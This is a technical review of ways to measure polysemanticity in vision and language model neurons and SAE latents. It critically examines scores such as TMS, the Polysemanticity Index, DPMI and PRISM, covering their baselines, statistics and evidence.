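Dreyer and colleagues tested their polysemanticity measure on neurons from three versions of ResNet. They showed people a neuron's top 20 image patches and asked how many distinct themes they saw. The researchers scored "one" as 0, "two" and "three or more" as 1, and "no common theme" as 0.5. A control question showed patches from either one very clear neuron or a mixture of two. The researchers discarded results with less than 72% accuracy on the control, which left 85 of 108.

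They report correlations above 0.74 between their measures and human judgement. They also tried two other ways of detecting polysemanticity, and both generally did significantly worse. One was clarity, which we would expect to do worse given the example.

The other alternative was the increase in clarity after clustering, meaning how much more alike the images are within clusters than overall. *PURE* (2024) had used a version of this with each neuron's top 100 images. It found that splitting them into two clusters raised clarity a little for most neurons and much more for a few hundred out of 2,048, which it took to be the more polysemantic ones. It also found a neuron whose images were dissimilar both overall and within clusters, much like our loose group.

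The increase in clarity does separate the two neurons in our example, at 0.31 for the cats and cars and zero for the loose group. Its results may be weaker because it also depends on how varied each theme is. Suppose a neuron responds to two themes, with a similarity of 0.5 within each and 0.1 across them. These themes are less alike than the cats and cars, but the increase in clarity is only 0.21. The measure on cluster sums rises to 0.81, because adding up the vectors removes most of the variety within each theme.

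The study supports using the score to detect whether a neuron has more than one theme. It doesn't show that the score can distinguish two themes from five, because the study counted both answers the same. Treating "no common theme" as halfway between one theme and several is also debatable.

### Overlap between active latents

Embedding models differ in how similar they make unrelated images look. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found an average similarity of 0.52 between images under CLIP but 0.07 under DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. The Monosemanticity Score (MS) was correspondingly higher with CLIP. They therefore proposed the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which needs no outside embedding model.

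TMS represents each image by the set of SAE latents that are active on it. A latent is active if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. The similarity of two images is the IoU of their active sets $B_n$ and $B_m$, $|B_n \cap B_m| / |B_n \cup B_m|$.

The psychologist Amos Tversky's general formula can put separate weights on the properties that only the first item has and those that only the second has, but Filus and Pokuciński set both weights to 1. A latent's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

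Suppose a latent fires for wings, and two bird photographs activate {wings, beak, feathers, sky} and {wings, beak, feathers, water}. The photographs share three of the five latents, so their similarity is 0.6.

If the second photograph shows an aircraft and activates {wings, engine, runway, sky}, the photographs share only two of six latents, and the similarity drops to 0.33.

Filus and Pokuciński trained 54 SAEs on features from DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, another vision-language model, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They compared TMS with MS latent by latent. For DINOv3, the rank correlation was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90, which they attribute to CLIP's inflated similarities.

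They did not test TMS on people. Instead, they trained a simple classifier on the latents, removed the latents most important to a class, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. SAEs with higher average scores generally showed larger drops. When they removed one latent, the correlation across the 18 SAEs for each model was:

| Model | TMS | MS |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 |
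| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

With so few SAEs, these differences are too small to favour either score. Removing four latents gave TMS a larger advantage for CLIP (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.65), but neither score's correlation was significant with 16 or more latents removed. The test also compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show that TMS identifies the right individual latents.

The number of active latents could explain part of the relationship. SAEs that allow fewer active latents tended to show larger drops, and their TMS also has a higher minimum, because any two images in the comparison share at least the latent being scored. If each image has ten active latents and they share only that one, their similarity is 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 active latents it is 1/127, or 0.008. This difference matters because the scores are low. One SAE that Filus and Pokuciński examined in detail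 averaged 0.084.

TMS also depends on what else appears in the activating inputs. A latent for bird wings scores well because beaks and feathers tend to appear alongside wings. But a latent for the colour red might fire on strawberries, buses and curtains, which share little else, and score badly despite responding to one property. Filus and Pokuciński recommend the score mainly for natural images, where concepts occur together in regular ways. The embedding scores have a similar weakness, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that clarity is low for very abstract concepts.

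### Weak, rare and related responses

A score based on the top 30 of 50,000 images uses only 0.06% of the data and leaves out how the neuron responds at lower activations. It could easily miss the response to dogs in Oikarinen and Weng's snowmobile neuron.

MS includes weaker activations but gives them less weight. Suppose a neuron responds to equal numbers of cats and cars, with the same similarities as before. MS is about 0.60 if both activate it equally, and 0.69 if the cars reach only 30% of the cats' activation. The neuron then looks more monosemantic, although it still responds to both. TMS avoids this problem because it weights all activations above the threshold equally.

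The SemanticLens measures have different problems with rare concepts and with more than two concepts. The table applies their formulas to invented sets of 30 images. Similarity is 0.9 within a group and 0.3 across groups, except between knives and forks, where it is 0.6.

| Top 30 images | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cats, 15 cars | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 29 cats, 1 car | 0.86 | 0.68 |
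| 10 each of three things | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 3 each of ten things | 0.34 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| 15 knives, 15 forks | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The formula ignores cluster size, so a single image of a car affects the polysemanticity score as much as 15 images of cars. This can help to reveal a rare concept, but one stray image can also make a neuron that responds to a single concept look polysemantic. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) guards against this by discarding clusters of fewer than five images.

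The polysemanticity score falls when there are more than two concepts, because the algorithm has only two clusters and must put unrelated things together. These mixed clusters resemble each other more than pure clusters would. For the set of ten things, the score depends on how the algorithm happens to group them. Clarity falls steadily in these cases, but it also falls for a single loose theme.

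One solution is to let the number of clusters vary. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) does this for language models by merging similar examples until the remaining clusters are further apart than a set distance, so the number of clusters depends on the distance chosen. Clustering algorithms can also divide images that form no natural groups. None of the scores in this section corrects for the separation that chance would produce, which the index in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) is designed to do.

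Faceted neurons fall between the clear cases. The knife-and-fork neuron scores 0.34, well above the score for a loose theme and well below the score for cats and cars, and the formula sets no threshold for polysemanticity. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* describes a neuron that fires for general underwater scenes and for scuba divers. Its images formed one cluster, so the paper calls it monosemantic. For another neuron, images of apples and sports formed separate clusters.

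Pach and colleagues' opening example of a polysemantic unit fires for vehicles from scooters to planes, but Gurnee and colleagues would probably call that unit faceted. Human ratings don't settle whether such a unit is polysemantic, because someone who sees knives, forks and spoons could reasonably report one theme or three.

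## Testing for separate clusters: the Polysemanticity Index

Clustering algorithms can divide images into clusters even when the images form no natural groups, so a score based on clusters needs a comparison with the clusters found in data without such groups. The Polysemanticity Index (PSI), published in August 2025, includes this comparison. It combines three measurements of a neuron's clusters and compares each with a null baseline, which is the set of values the same measurement gives on randomised data.

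PSI was tested on ResNet-50, using images from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. For each neuron, the method takes the 50 image patches that activate it most and turns them into vectors with CLIP. It then splits the vectors into two, three, four or five clusters, choosing the number with the best silhouette score. Because the minimum is two clusters, the method splits even a perfectly monosemantic neuron, so the PSI score must be low when the split is meaningless.

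### Three measurements of the clusters

The silhouette score, $S$, measures how well separated the clusters are. For patch $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other patches in its own cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and $S$ is the average over all patches. It ranges from −1 to 1. If distance is one minus cosine similarity, the invented cats and cars from the last section have distances of 0.1 within groups and 0.7 across them, which gives a silhouette of 0.86. The loose theme scores 0, because every distance is the same. But the knives and forks score 0.75, nearly as much as the cats and cars. The silhouette depends on how tight the clusters are relative to the gap between them, so two tight clusters score well even if their subjects are closely related.

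The second measurement, $Q$, is the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the class labels of the images. Mutual information measures how much a patch's cluster reveals about its class. Dividing it by an average of the entropies of the clusters and the labels puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. If one cluster contains only patches from "tabby cat" images and the other only patches from "sports car" images, $Q$ is 1.

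Raw values of $Q$ are hard to interpret without a baseline, because even a random split can give a value well above zero. Suppose the 50 patches come from 50 different classes, and we split them at random into two halves. No class appears twice, so knowing a patch's class tells us its cluster. If we divide by the plain average of the entropies, $Q$ is 0.30 for every such split.

The third measurement, $D$, uses CLIP's text encoder to estimate how much the clusters differ in meaning. The researchers built 1,602 text prompts by putting 200 class names and 67 generic concepts into six templates. They describe this vocabulary as open, but three quarters of its terms are the class names already used for $Q$, so $D$ and $Q$ are not independent evidence. $D$ also depends on the choice of text encoder.

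### Why chance gives 0.125

Each measurement has its own baseline, estimated from 20 random samples. If the baseline has mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the calibrated silhouette is

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{S - \mu_0}{\sigma_0},$$

and the other two are calibrated in the same way. The first step measures how far the neuron is from chance in standard deviations, and the second squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The index is the product:

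$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat S \, \hat Q \, \hat D.$$

A neuron exactly at chance has $z = 0$ on all three measurements. Each calibrated value is then 0.5, and the product is $0.5^3 = 0.125$. The product is 0.39 for a neuron one standard deviation above chance on all three measurements, and 0.02 for a neuron one standard deviation below chance on all three.

Multiplying the three measurements is meant to give a neuron a high score only if all three are high. This works at the top of the scale, but lower scores are ambiguous. A score of about 0.25 can come from a neuron with extremely clear clusters that are at chance on $Q$ and $D$, or from one that is only half a standard deviation above chance on all three measurements. The PSI paper acknowledges that a single number loses information and recommends looking at the three calibrated values separately.

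The baseline also uses only twenty samples, so its estimated mean is typically off by about 0.22 standard deviations, which shifts a calibrated value near 0.5 by about 0.05.

### Telling real neurons from randomised ones

The researchers compared real neurons with randomised data (the null) in layer3 and layer4, the last two of ResNet-50's four stages. Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen null one. A value of 0.5 means the score does not distinguish the two groups, and 1 means the real neuron always scores higher.

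| Score | layer4 | layer3 |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| Silhouette only | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Class labels only | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| Text distinctness only | 0.874 | 0.820 |

One sentence of the paper gives the AUROC of the full index in layer4 as 0.599 and calls it impressive. That would be only slightly better than guessing, and the table gives a different figure, which fits the component results much better.

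Even if we accept the table, its numbers do not show that PSI separates polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones, because they only compare real neurons with randomised data. If nearly every neuron in layer4 beats the baseline, then either nearly all of them are polysemantic or a neuron can beat the baseline without being polysemantic. The second seems more likely. *PURE* treated only a few hundred late neurons as the more polysemantic ones, and identified others with a single clear subject, such as human arms or crowds. The PSI paper also describes a layer4 neuron that fires consistently on dog faces.

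### The silhouette baseline

The paper describes the baseline for the silhouette as random rotations, meant to destroy the geometric structure that the silhouette measures, but rotation preserves that structure. As with the pentagon of feature directions, rotating all the vectors together preserves their inner products and lengths, so every cosine distance stays the same. The silhouette is calculated entirely from these distances, so it doesn't change either. Running the clustering again makes no difference, apart from small variations caused by random starting points.

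With the baseline as described, all 20 null samples should have the same silhouette as the neuron itself. The difference $S - \mu_0$ is then zero or close to it, and $\hat S$ should be near 0.5 for every neuron, however clear its clusters are. (If the samples are identical, $z$ is zero divided by zero, and the calculation needs a rule for that case.) The AUROC for the silhouette alone should therefore be about 0.5, but the paper reports 1.000 in layer4 and says this is expected.

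The description of the baseline and the reported result cannot both be right. If the baseline was a rotation of the whole set, as described, the silhouette contributes the same factor of about 0.5 to every neuron, so PSI cannot exceed about 0.5 and its ranking of neurons depends only on class labels and text prompts. If the result is right, the baseline was something else, and readers cannot tell whether the comparison was fair.

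It is easy to make an unfair baseline that every neuron beats. For example, giving each patch its own random rotation would turn the patches into unrelated directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space. This would destroy any clusters, but also everything else the patches have in common. Fifty pictures of dog faces could then have a better silhouette than random directions just because they vary in ordinary ways, such as pose and background.

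### A baseline that would work

Statisticians have long studied this problem. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a test called SigClust, which compares the data with simulated data from a single Gaussian distribution, a cloud with one centre. Its score is the variation within two clusters divided by the total variation. Rotating the data doesn't change this score either, so simulating the cloud only requires estimating how far it spreads along each of its main axes, not its orientation.

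An equivalent baseline for PSI would work like this:

1. Fit one Gaussian cloud to the neuron's 50 patch vectors, keeping their mean and their spread.
2. Draw 50 new vectors from it and rescale them to length 1. The mean has to be kept because cosine distances change when all the vectors shift, unlike SigClust's score.
3. Cluster the new vectors in the same way as the real ones, including the choice between two and five clusters.
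4. Record the silhouette, repeat the simulation many times, and see how often it matches or beats the real value.

The first step is hard because 50 points cannot determine a full covariance matrix in 512 dimensions. SigClust therefore assumes that the data vary widely in a few directions and have the same small amount of noise in all the others.

The third step matters because silhouettes for different numbers of clusters aren't directly comparable. Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, recommend calibrating each number separately, then choosing the one whose score exceeds its own baseline by the most standard deviations. They calculate the probability of a result at least this strong under the baseline as

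$$p = \frac{\text{simulations that match or beat the real score} + 1}{\text{simulations} + 1}.$$

With 20 simulations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05. Even if none of layer4's 2,048 neurons had real clusters, we would expect nearly 100 of them to reach it. Several hundred simulations per neuron would give a more useful test.

Rejecting a single Gaussian would still not prove that a neuron has two themes. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) points out that if a cluster is defined as a single Gaussian, uniformly distributed data may not count as one cluster, though most people would see only one. Hennig and Lin argue more generally that data can have structure other than clustering, and that rejecting a baseline without this structure is not evidence of clusters. They therefore want a baseline tailored to each kind of data. For a neuron's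 top patches, the baseline might need to allow for near-duplicate photographs, which form tight groups whatever the neuron responds to.

### Does polysemanticity rise with depth?

The PSI paper's main empirical claim is that neurons become more polysemantic deeper in the network. The median PSI in layer4 is above the 75th percentile in layer3, and a statistical test indicates that the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper suggests that deeper layers pack complex concepts into fewer neurons through superposition.

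The difference could instead come from the labels. High-scoring layer3 neurons tend to respond to textures and simple patterns, such as fur, stripes or latticework, while those in layer4 respond to object parts such as car wheels and bird wings. A layer3 neuron might respond to both stripes and latticework. Each occurs in images of many classes, so the neuron's clusters may match the class labels no better than chance. In that case, its PSI is only about 0.5 even if it scores near the maximum on the other two measurements, while a neuron that mixes two object classes can score close to 1. Calibration doesn't correct this, because comparing against the baseline only shows whether the clusters match the labels better than chance, and this neuron's clusters don't.

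The silhouette, which uses no labels, also has a higher AUROC in layer4, but that comparison depends on the unexplained baseline, so it doesn't settle the question. Labels for textures and colours, like those in Network Dissection's dataset, would provide another check.

In *CoE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a different trend for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with polysemanticity scores lowest in the final stage and highest in the intermediate ones. To compute a neuron's score, they have GPT-4o write a fixed number of short descriptions for each image patch that strongly activates it, covering 13 kinds of property, including colour, texture and shape. They merge descriptions with the same meaning and calculate the entropy of how often each remaining one occurs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is low when a few descriptions recur across the patches and rises as the descriptions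 become more varied.

The entropy score has roughly the opposite bias to PSI, which gives a low score to a neuron whose clusters it cannot match to labels. When a patch doesn't show a property shared with the others, GPT-4o has to write a description specific to that patch. If it fails to recognise what a neuron's patches have in common, it will produce many one-off descriptions, and the neuron will look highly polysemantic. If content in earlier layers is harder to name, this alone could make PSI rise and entropy fall with depth.

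Human judgements don't show a clear trend either. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. In most of the nine vision models tested, which included ResNet-50, a layer's position poorly predicted how well people did. This is only indirect evidence, since people can do well on a polysemantic unit if the example images show all its themes.

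A more cautious reading of the depth result is that mixtures in late layers are easier to separate and name. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected this when they chose the last layer of ResNet-50 for splitting neurons. One neuron there responds to unrelated content in images of digital clocks and cauliflowers, and they replaced it with two neurons that each respond mainly to one of these. Its images show that such a neuron exists, but not whether late layers contain more of them.

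### Swapping patches

To test whether the clusters reflect what actually drives a neuron, the researchers took ten high-scoring neurons from layer4 and edited images. In each image they replaced the patch that activated the neuron most and measured how its activation changed. There were five versions:

| Edit | Change in activation |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster | rose by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range |
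| Patch from the neuron's other cluster | fell |
| Patch from an unrelated neuron | fell |
| Patch from the same cluster, placed elsewhere | about zero at the original position |
| Change to a different part of the image | no comparable increase |

The first edit differed significantly from each of the other four. This is reasonable evidence that patches within a cluster are interchangeable for the neuron and that editing an image does not by itself raise its activation.

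The result for the other cluster is puzzling, though, because those patches are also among the 50 that activate the neuron most. If the neuron responds to both columns and foliage, replacing a column with foliage should leave it strongly active, yet the activation fell. The paper presents this as evidence that the neuron is tuned to one particular cluster, which is hard to reconcile with calling it polysemantic. Perhaps a patch's effect depends on its surroundings, so foliage pasted into a picture of a building activates the neuron less than it did in its original image.

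A more direct test would be to paste patches from both clusters onto a neutral background and check that each activates the neuron more than random patches do. The test would also include neurons with low PSI, because even a neuron that detects only dog faces should respond to a swapped-in dog face. Success on ten high-scoring neurons therefore can't show that the index identifies the polysemantic ones.

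### Forty patches or fifty

The ranking of neurons also depends heavily on the number of patches. When the researchers recalculated PSI with fewer patches, the rank correlation with the 50-patch ranking was about 0.21 for 10 patches, 0.41 for 30 and 0.42 for 40. The paper describes the rankings as robust to reasonable changes in settings, but notes in the caption to these results that they remain sensitive to the number of patches.

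A correlation of 0.42 is low for two measurements that share most of their data, since a neuron's top 40 patches are all among its top 50. If the scores were normally distributed, only about 30% of the neurons scoring in the top 10% with 50 patches would also do so with 40, compared with 10% by chance. Averages over a whole layer are less affected by this noise, but a single neuron's PSI is weak evidence about that neuron.

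Gupta and Kumar have since proposed a different index in *DPMI*. It combines the number of clusters, which a statistical model infers from the data, with a measure of how far apart the clusters are. They also tested the index on cases with known answers, which the comparison with randomised data could not provide. On a toy benchmark, its rank correlation with the true degree of polysemanticity was 0.755, better than seven alternatives. On a small transformer trained to do modular arithmetic, where a separate mathematical analysis shows what each neuron does, the correlation was 0.255. This is well above chance but accounts for less than 7% of the variation in the neurons' ranks.

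## Measuring polysemanticity in language model neurons

Most of the scores so far come from work on image networks. In a language model, each MLP neuron has an activation at every token, which depends only on that token and the text before it. A neuron that fires on the word "return" might therefore respond to the word itself, to computer code in general, or to the word only in one programming language.

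A researcher also has to decide how much text counts as one input. A long passage gives hundreds of activations, and many methods reduce them to one number. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one rare word and 0.5 throughout legal documents. In a passage of 512 tokens, one occurrence of the word adds only 0.02 to the average activation. Ranking passages by their average activation puts the legal documents first, while ranking them by their maximum puts passages containing the rare word first.

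The sign of an activation also matters. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. But in the gated MLPs of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, hidden units can take either sign. If a neuron reaches 4 on dates and −4 on legal terms, the two activations change the layer's output by equal amounts in opposite directions, but a score based on the highest activations reflects only the dates.

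Text corpora are also far larger than most image collections. The top 20 activations over 10 billion tokens represent one token in 500 million, so they can miss most of what a neuron does. But a random sample will probably contain no examples of a very rare concept.

### Probing for one concept at a time

Gurnee and colleagues began with concepts and looked for neurons that detect them. They labelled text for more than 100 properties in ten categories, including natural language, programming language, part of speech and facts about people. For each property, they trained linear classifiers that could use only $k$ neurons. When $k$ is 1, the classifier uses the single neuron that best predicts the property. They did this for seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

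Early layers contained the neurons described above, which respond to many unrelated word combinations. The weights in these layers also suggest more superposition. Middle layers contained neurons that appear to be monosemantic, each responding to one kind of text, such as French, Go code or US patent documents. One of these fires on "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting text of that kind and barely affected other text. In the smallest model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French by 8% on average. In the largest model, which had about 40 times as many neurons, the increase was only 0.2%.

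Gurnee and colleagues scored each classifier by its F1, which combines precision (the share of tokens it flags that have the property) and recall (the share of tokens with the property that it flags). These names are the reverse of those used earlier. Precision in this sense depends heavily on which other tokens are in the test. Suppose the goal is to find a neuron that responds to politicians. A neuron for people's names would pass a test that compares politicians' names with random words, and a neuron for politics in general would pass one that compares them only with the names of other people.

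One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw counts. The rest were on section titles. Suppose paper titles make up one token in 1,000, and a neuron fires on all of them and on another 1.5 tokens per 1,000. In ordinary text, paper titles account for 40% of its activations. But in a test with equal numbers of paper-title tokens and random other tokens, the neuron fires on only 0.15% of the others, so paper titles account for more than 99%. These percentages would be the same if the other tokens were unrelated to titles.

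A neuron that activates on nearly every example of a property, and on many other tokens, could be polysemantic or could represent something broader. All the compound-word neurons showed this pattern, and they respond to unrelated things. A passive-verb neuron in the largest model also showed it, but the other tokens it activated on were closely related ones, namely neighbouring prepositions and certain past participles. Someone has to read the text that activates a neuron to tell these cases apart. When Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that had seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete, they found that most responded to anything about the sport, while the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

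They also say that proving a neuron is monosemantic is extremely difficult. Their French neuron fires on French names in English text, so one would first have to decide what counts as French, then search billions of tokens for exceptions.

### Coordinates shared between concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used labelled datasets to directly measure how much concepts share coordinates. For each concept in a dataset, they listed the 80 coordinates with the highest average activation. They then divided the number of coordinates that appeared on all the lists by the number that appeared on at least one.

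This overlap was about 38% across four parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and about 18% in an SAE with about 16,000 latents trained on that model. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia articles on 14 topics, the overlap in the original model was nearly 9%. An SAE with about 65,000 latents had less overlap than the smaller SAE on all five datasets.

The lists share more of their entries than these percentages suggest, because the divisor counts every coordinate that appears on at least one list. If four lists of 80 coordinates have an overlap of 38%, then between 36 and 57 of the coordinates on each list appear on all four.

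But a coordinate shared between lists need not be polysemantic. Suppose one stays near 20 on every token while most others vary around zero. It will appear on every list, even though its activation doesn't depend on the part of speech. Fereidouni and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when they extend the measure to all active latents. They leave out the original model because all its coordinates are always active, which makes the overlap uninformative. Taking only the top 80 reduces the problem, but a coordinate with a high constant level still gets onto every list.

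If we shuffled the concept labels, every "concept" would be a random mixture with nearly the same averages, so the lists would be almost identical and the overlap would approach 100%. A high overlap can therefore mean either that coordinates respond to several concepts or that they don't distinguish between concepts at all. Part of the improvement from SAEs may also come simply from their ability to store a constant offset in the bias term instead of using a latent.

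One solution is to subtract each coordinate's average before ranking. It would be better to compute this average on ordinary text from outside the dataset than on the dataset itself. If the concepts have equally many examples, no coordinate can be above its dataset average for all of them, so subtracting that average would make the overlap across all concepts zero by construction.

Another problem with the study's comparison is that its "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, the hidden state that a transformer layer passes on. The residual stream has no privileged basis, as with the CLIP coordinates in the study by Pach and colleagues, so we would expect mixed responses whether or not the model's MLP neurons are polysemantic.

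### Concepts in different activation ranges

A neuron might respond to several concepts at different strengths, which a list of top coordinates cannot show. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* plotted a coordinate's activations separately for each class in a dataset. In Llama-3.2-3B, the activations for one class usually formed a bell curve, and different classes had different averages. On a news dataset, stories about microprocessors produced activations near one coordinate's typical level for technology. Technology stories that produced higher activations were more about business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet.

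The researchers tested whether these ranges matter by trying to make a model forget one class. They compared zeroing whole coordinates with zeroing them only when the activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of that class's average. The table shows how much accuracy fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and dataset | Whole coordinate: target class | Whole coordinate: other classes | Range only: target class | Range only: other classes |
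|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Llama, news | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Restricting the edit to a range did less damage to the other classes every time, so the activation level carries some information about the class. But the paper describes the ranges as having minimal overlap, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama results. Each range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the class average. If two classes have equally wide bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, the range for one class also catches 93% of the other. The averages would have to be 3.8 standard deviations apart to reduce this to 10%. The clearer separation in GPT-2 may come partly from fine-tuning, since the researchers had trained GPT-2, but not Llama, to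 classify these datasets.

These are also residual-stream coordinates, which sum contributions from many layers, so bell curves are not surprising. An MLP neuron that is close to zero on most tokens would have a different distribution. But the main point probably still applies to MLP neurons, and Oikarinen and Weng's image neuron for snowmobiles and dogs is an example of it.

Fereidouni and colleagues turned the idea into a separability score for each coordinate. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of its activations on concept $i$, let $\bar f$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be entropy in bits. Then

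$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar f) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

The score is 0 if the coordinate has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if no two distributions overlap. On DBpedia, it averaged 0.41 for the original Gemma model, 0.62 for the smaller SAE and 0.68 for the larger one. The researchers interpret higher separability as higher monosemanticity, reasoning that a neuron with a distinct range for each concept may still count as monosemantic.

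The score measures how well an activation identifies the concept, rather than how few concepts the neuron responds to. A neuron with a different activation level for each of four topics, with no overlap, scores 1 although it responds to all four. A neuron with one level for sport and another for the other three topics responds specifically to sport but scores only 0.64. The score is useful for editing a model. Across the models and datasets tested, it had a correlation of 0.77 with how selectively partial edits removed a concept.

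A separate rule sets the score to 1 when all of a coordinate's activations belong to one concept. An SAE latent that rarely fires can easily meet this condition, but a coordinate that is always active hardly ever does, so the rule may explain some of the SAEs' advantage.

If concepts do occupy different ranges, scores based on top activations will miss some of them. Suppose a neuron's activations average 3 for politics, 2 for business and 1 for sport, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the three topics are equally common. The top 1% of activations are almost all about politics, because a business story's activation would have to be more than four standard deviations above the business average to be among them. A score based only on the top 1% would therefore make the neuron look monosemantic.

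### PRISM: clusters with written labels

Early automated methods gave each neuron one description. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 read text that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and describe what it responded to. A language model then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the description was scored by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score depends partly on how well the predicting model guesses. A neuron that responds to two unrelated concepts gets either a description of one of them or a vague one that covers both.

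Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, instead wrote several descriptions for each neuron and compared them:

1. Run excerpts of 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, through the model and average the neuron's activations over each excerpt.
2. Sample 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of these averages.
3. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a sentence encoder and divide the vectors into five clusters.
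4. Give Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, the 20 highest-activating excerpts from each cluster. Highlight the tokens with the strongest positive activations and ask for a short label.
5. Turn the five labels into vectors and average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs.

The result is called a polysemanticity score, but a lower value means the neuron is more polysemantic. One neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic received labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

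The sentence encoder compares whole excerpts, not the words that activate the neuron. If a neuron fires on "however", the clusters may separate recipes from sports reports because they are different kinds of text. The highlighting in step 4 should help Gemini give all five clusters similar labels, but the result depends on whether Gemini identifies the shared word separately each time.

#### Do the labels describe the neuron?

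To check a label, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts about it and compared their activations with those of 1,000 unrelated texts. The AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used to test PSI, is here the probability that a text about the label activates the neuron more than an unrelated one. They also tested labels that Gemini wrote for random sentences and labels taken from other neurons. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

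| Labels | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's own clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best random label scores well above 0.5 because it is the best of five, so the right baseline for the first column is 0.65 to 0.68. The real labels clearly beat this baseline, but their average score is much lower than their best, which suggests that some of the five labels describe little of what activates the neuron.

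The paper also compares the best of PRISM's five labels with OpenAI's single description, which scored 0.64, so PRISM has five chances to score well and OpenAI has one. PRISM's average of 0.65 is practically the same as OpenAI's score, which suggests that one of the five labels is usually better, not that all five are.

#### Results by model and layer

The main comparison covered about 60 neurons or latents from three layers of each of four models. Label similarity showed no consistent trend with depth. Similarity was highest for SAE latents from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was low in all three layers and often close to the similarity of labels taken from different neurons.

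The differences among each Llama neuron's labels are weak evidence that the neurons are extremely polysemantic, because the labels averaged an AUC of only 0.52, the same as GPT-2 XL neurons scored with each other's labels. If the labels are mostly wrong, they will differ from each other whatever the neuron responds to. PRISM also uses only positive activations, so it misses half of what a gated neuron can do.

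Similar labels can also make a latent look more monosemantic than it is. Five similar labels are weak evidence of monosemanticity if they are inaccurate. The best label for a Gemma Scope latent had an average AUC of 0.54, and the average label scored only 0.43.

To check the automatic score against human judgement, one author labelled the clusters for only six neurons or latents, without seeing Gemini's labels, and rated how varied the clusters were. The paper reports a high correlation between these ratings and the automatic score but gives no figure.

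#### Why five clusters don't mean five concepts

The clustering algorithm always returns five clusters, so the number of clusters doesn't depend on the neuron. The score depends on how similar the five labels are. For example, suppose two labels have a similarity of 0.9 if they describe the same concept and 0.3 otherwise.

| Concepts | Clusters for each concept | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
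| 1 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4 and 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 3, 1 and 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2, 2 and 1 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 each | 0.30 |

The score changes with the clustering, even when the number of concepts stays the same. Five loosely related concepts with a similarity of 0.54 would get the same score as two unrelated ones. If a neuron responds to ten concepts, some clusters have to mix them, but each cluster still gets a single label. The score therefore measures how diverse the labels are. Like the SemanticLens polysemanticity score, it ignores cluster size.

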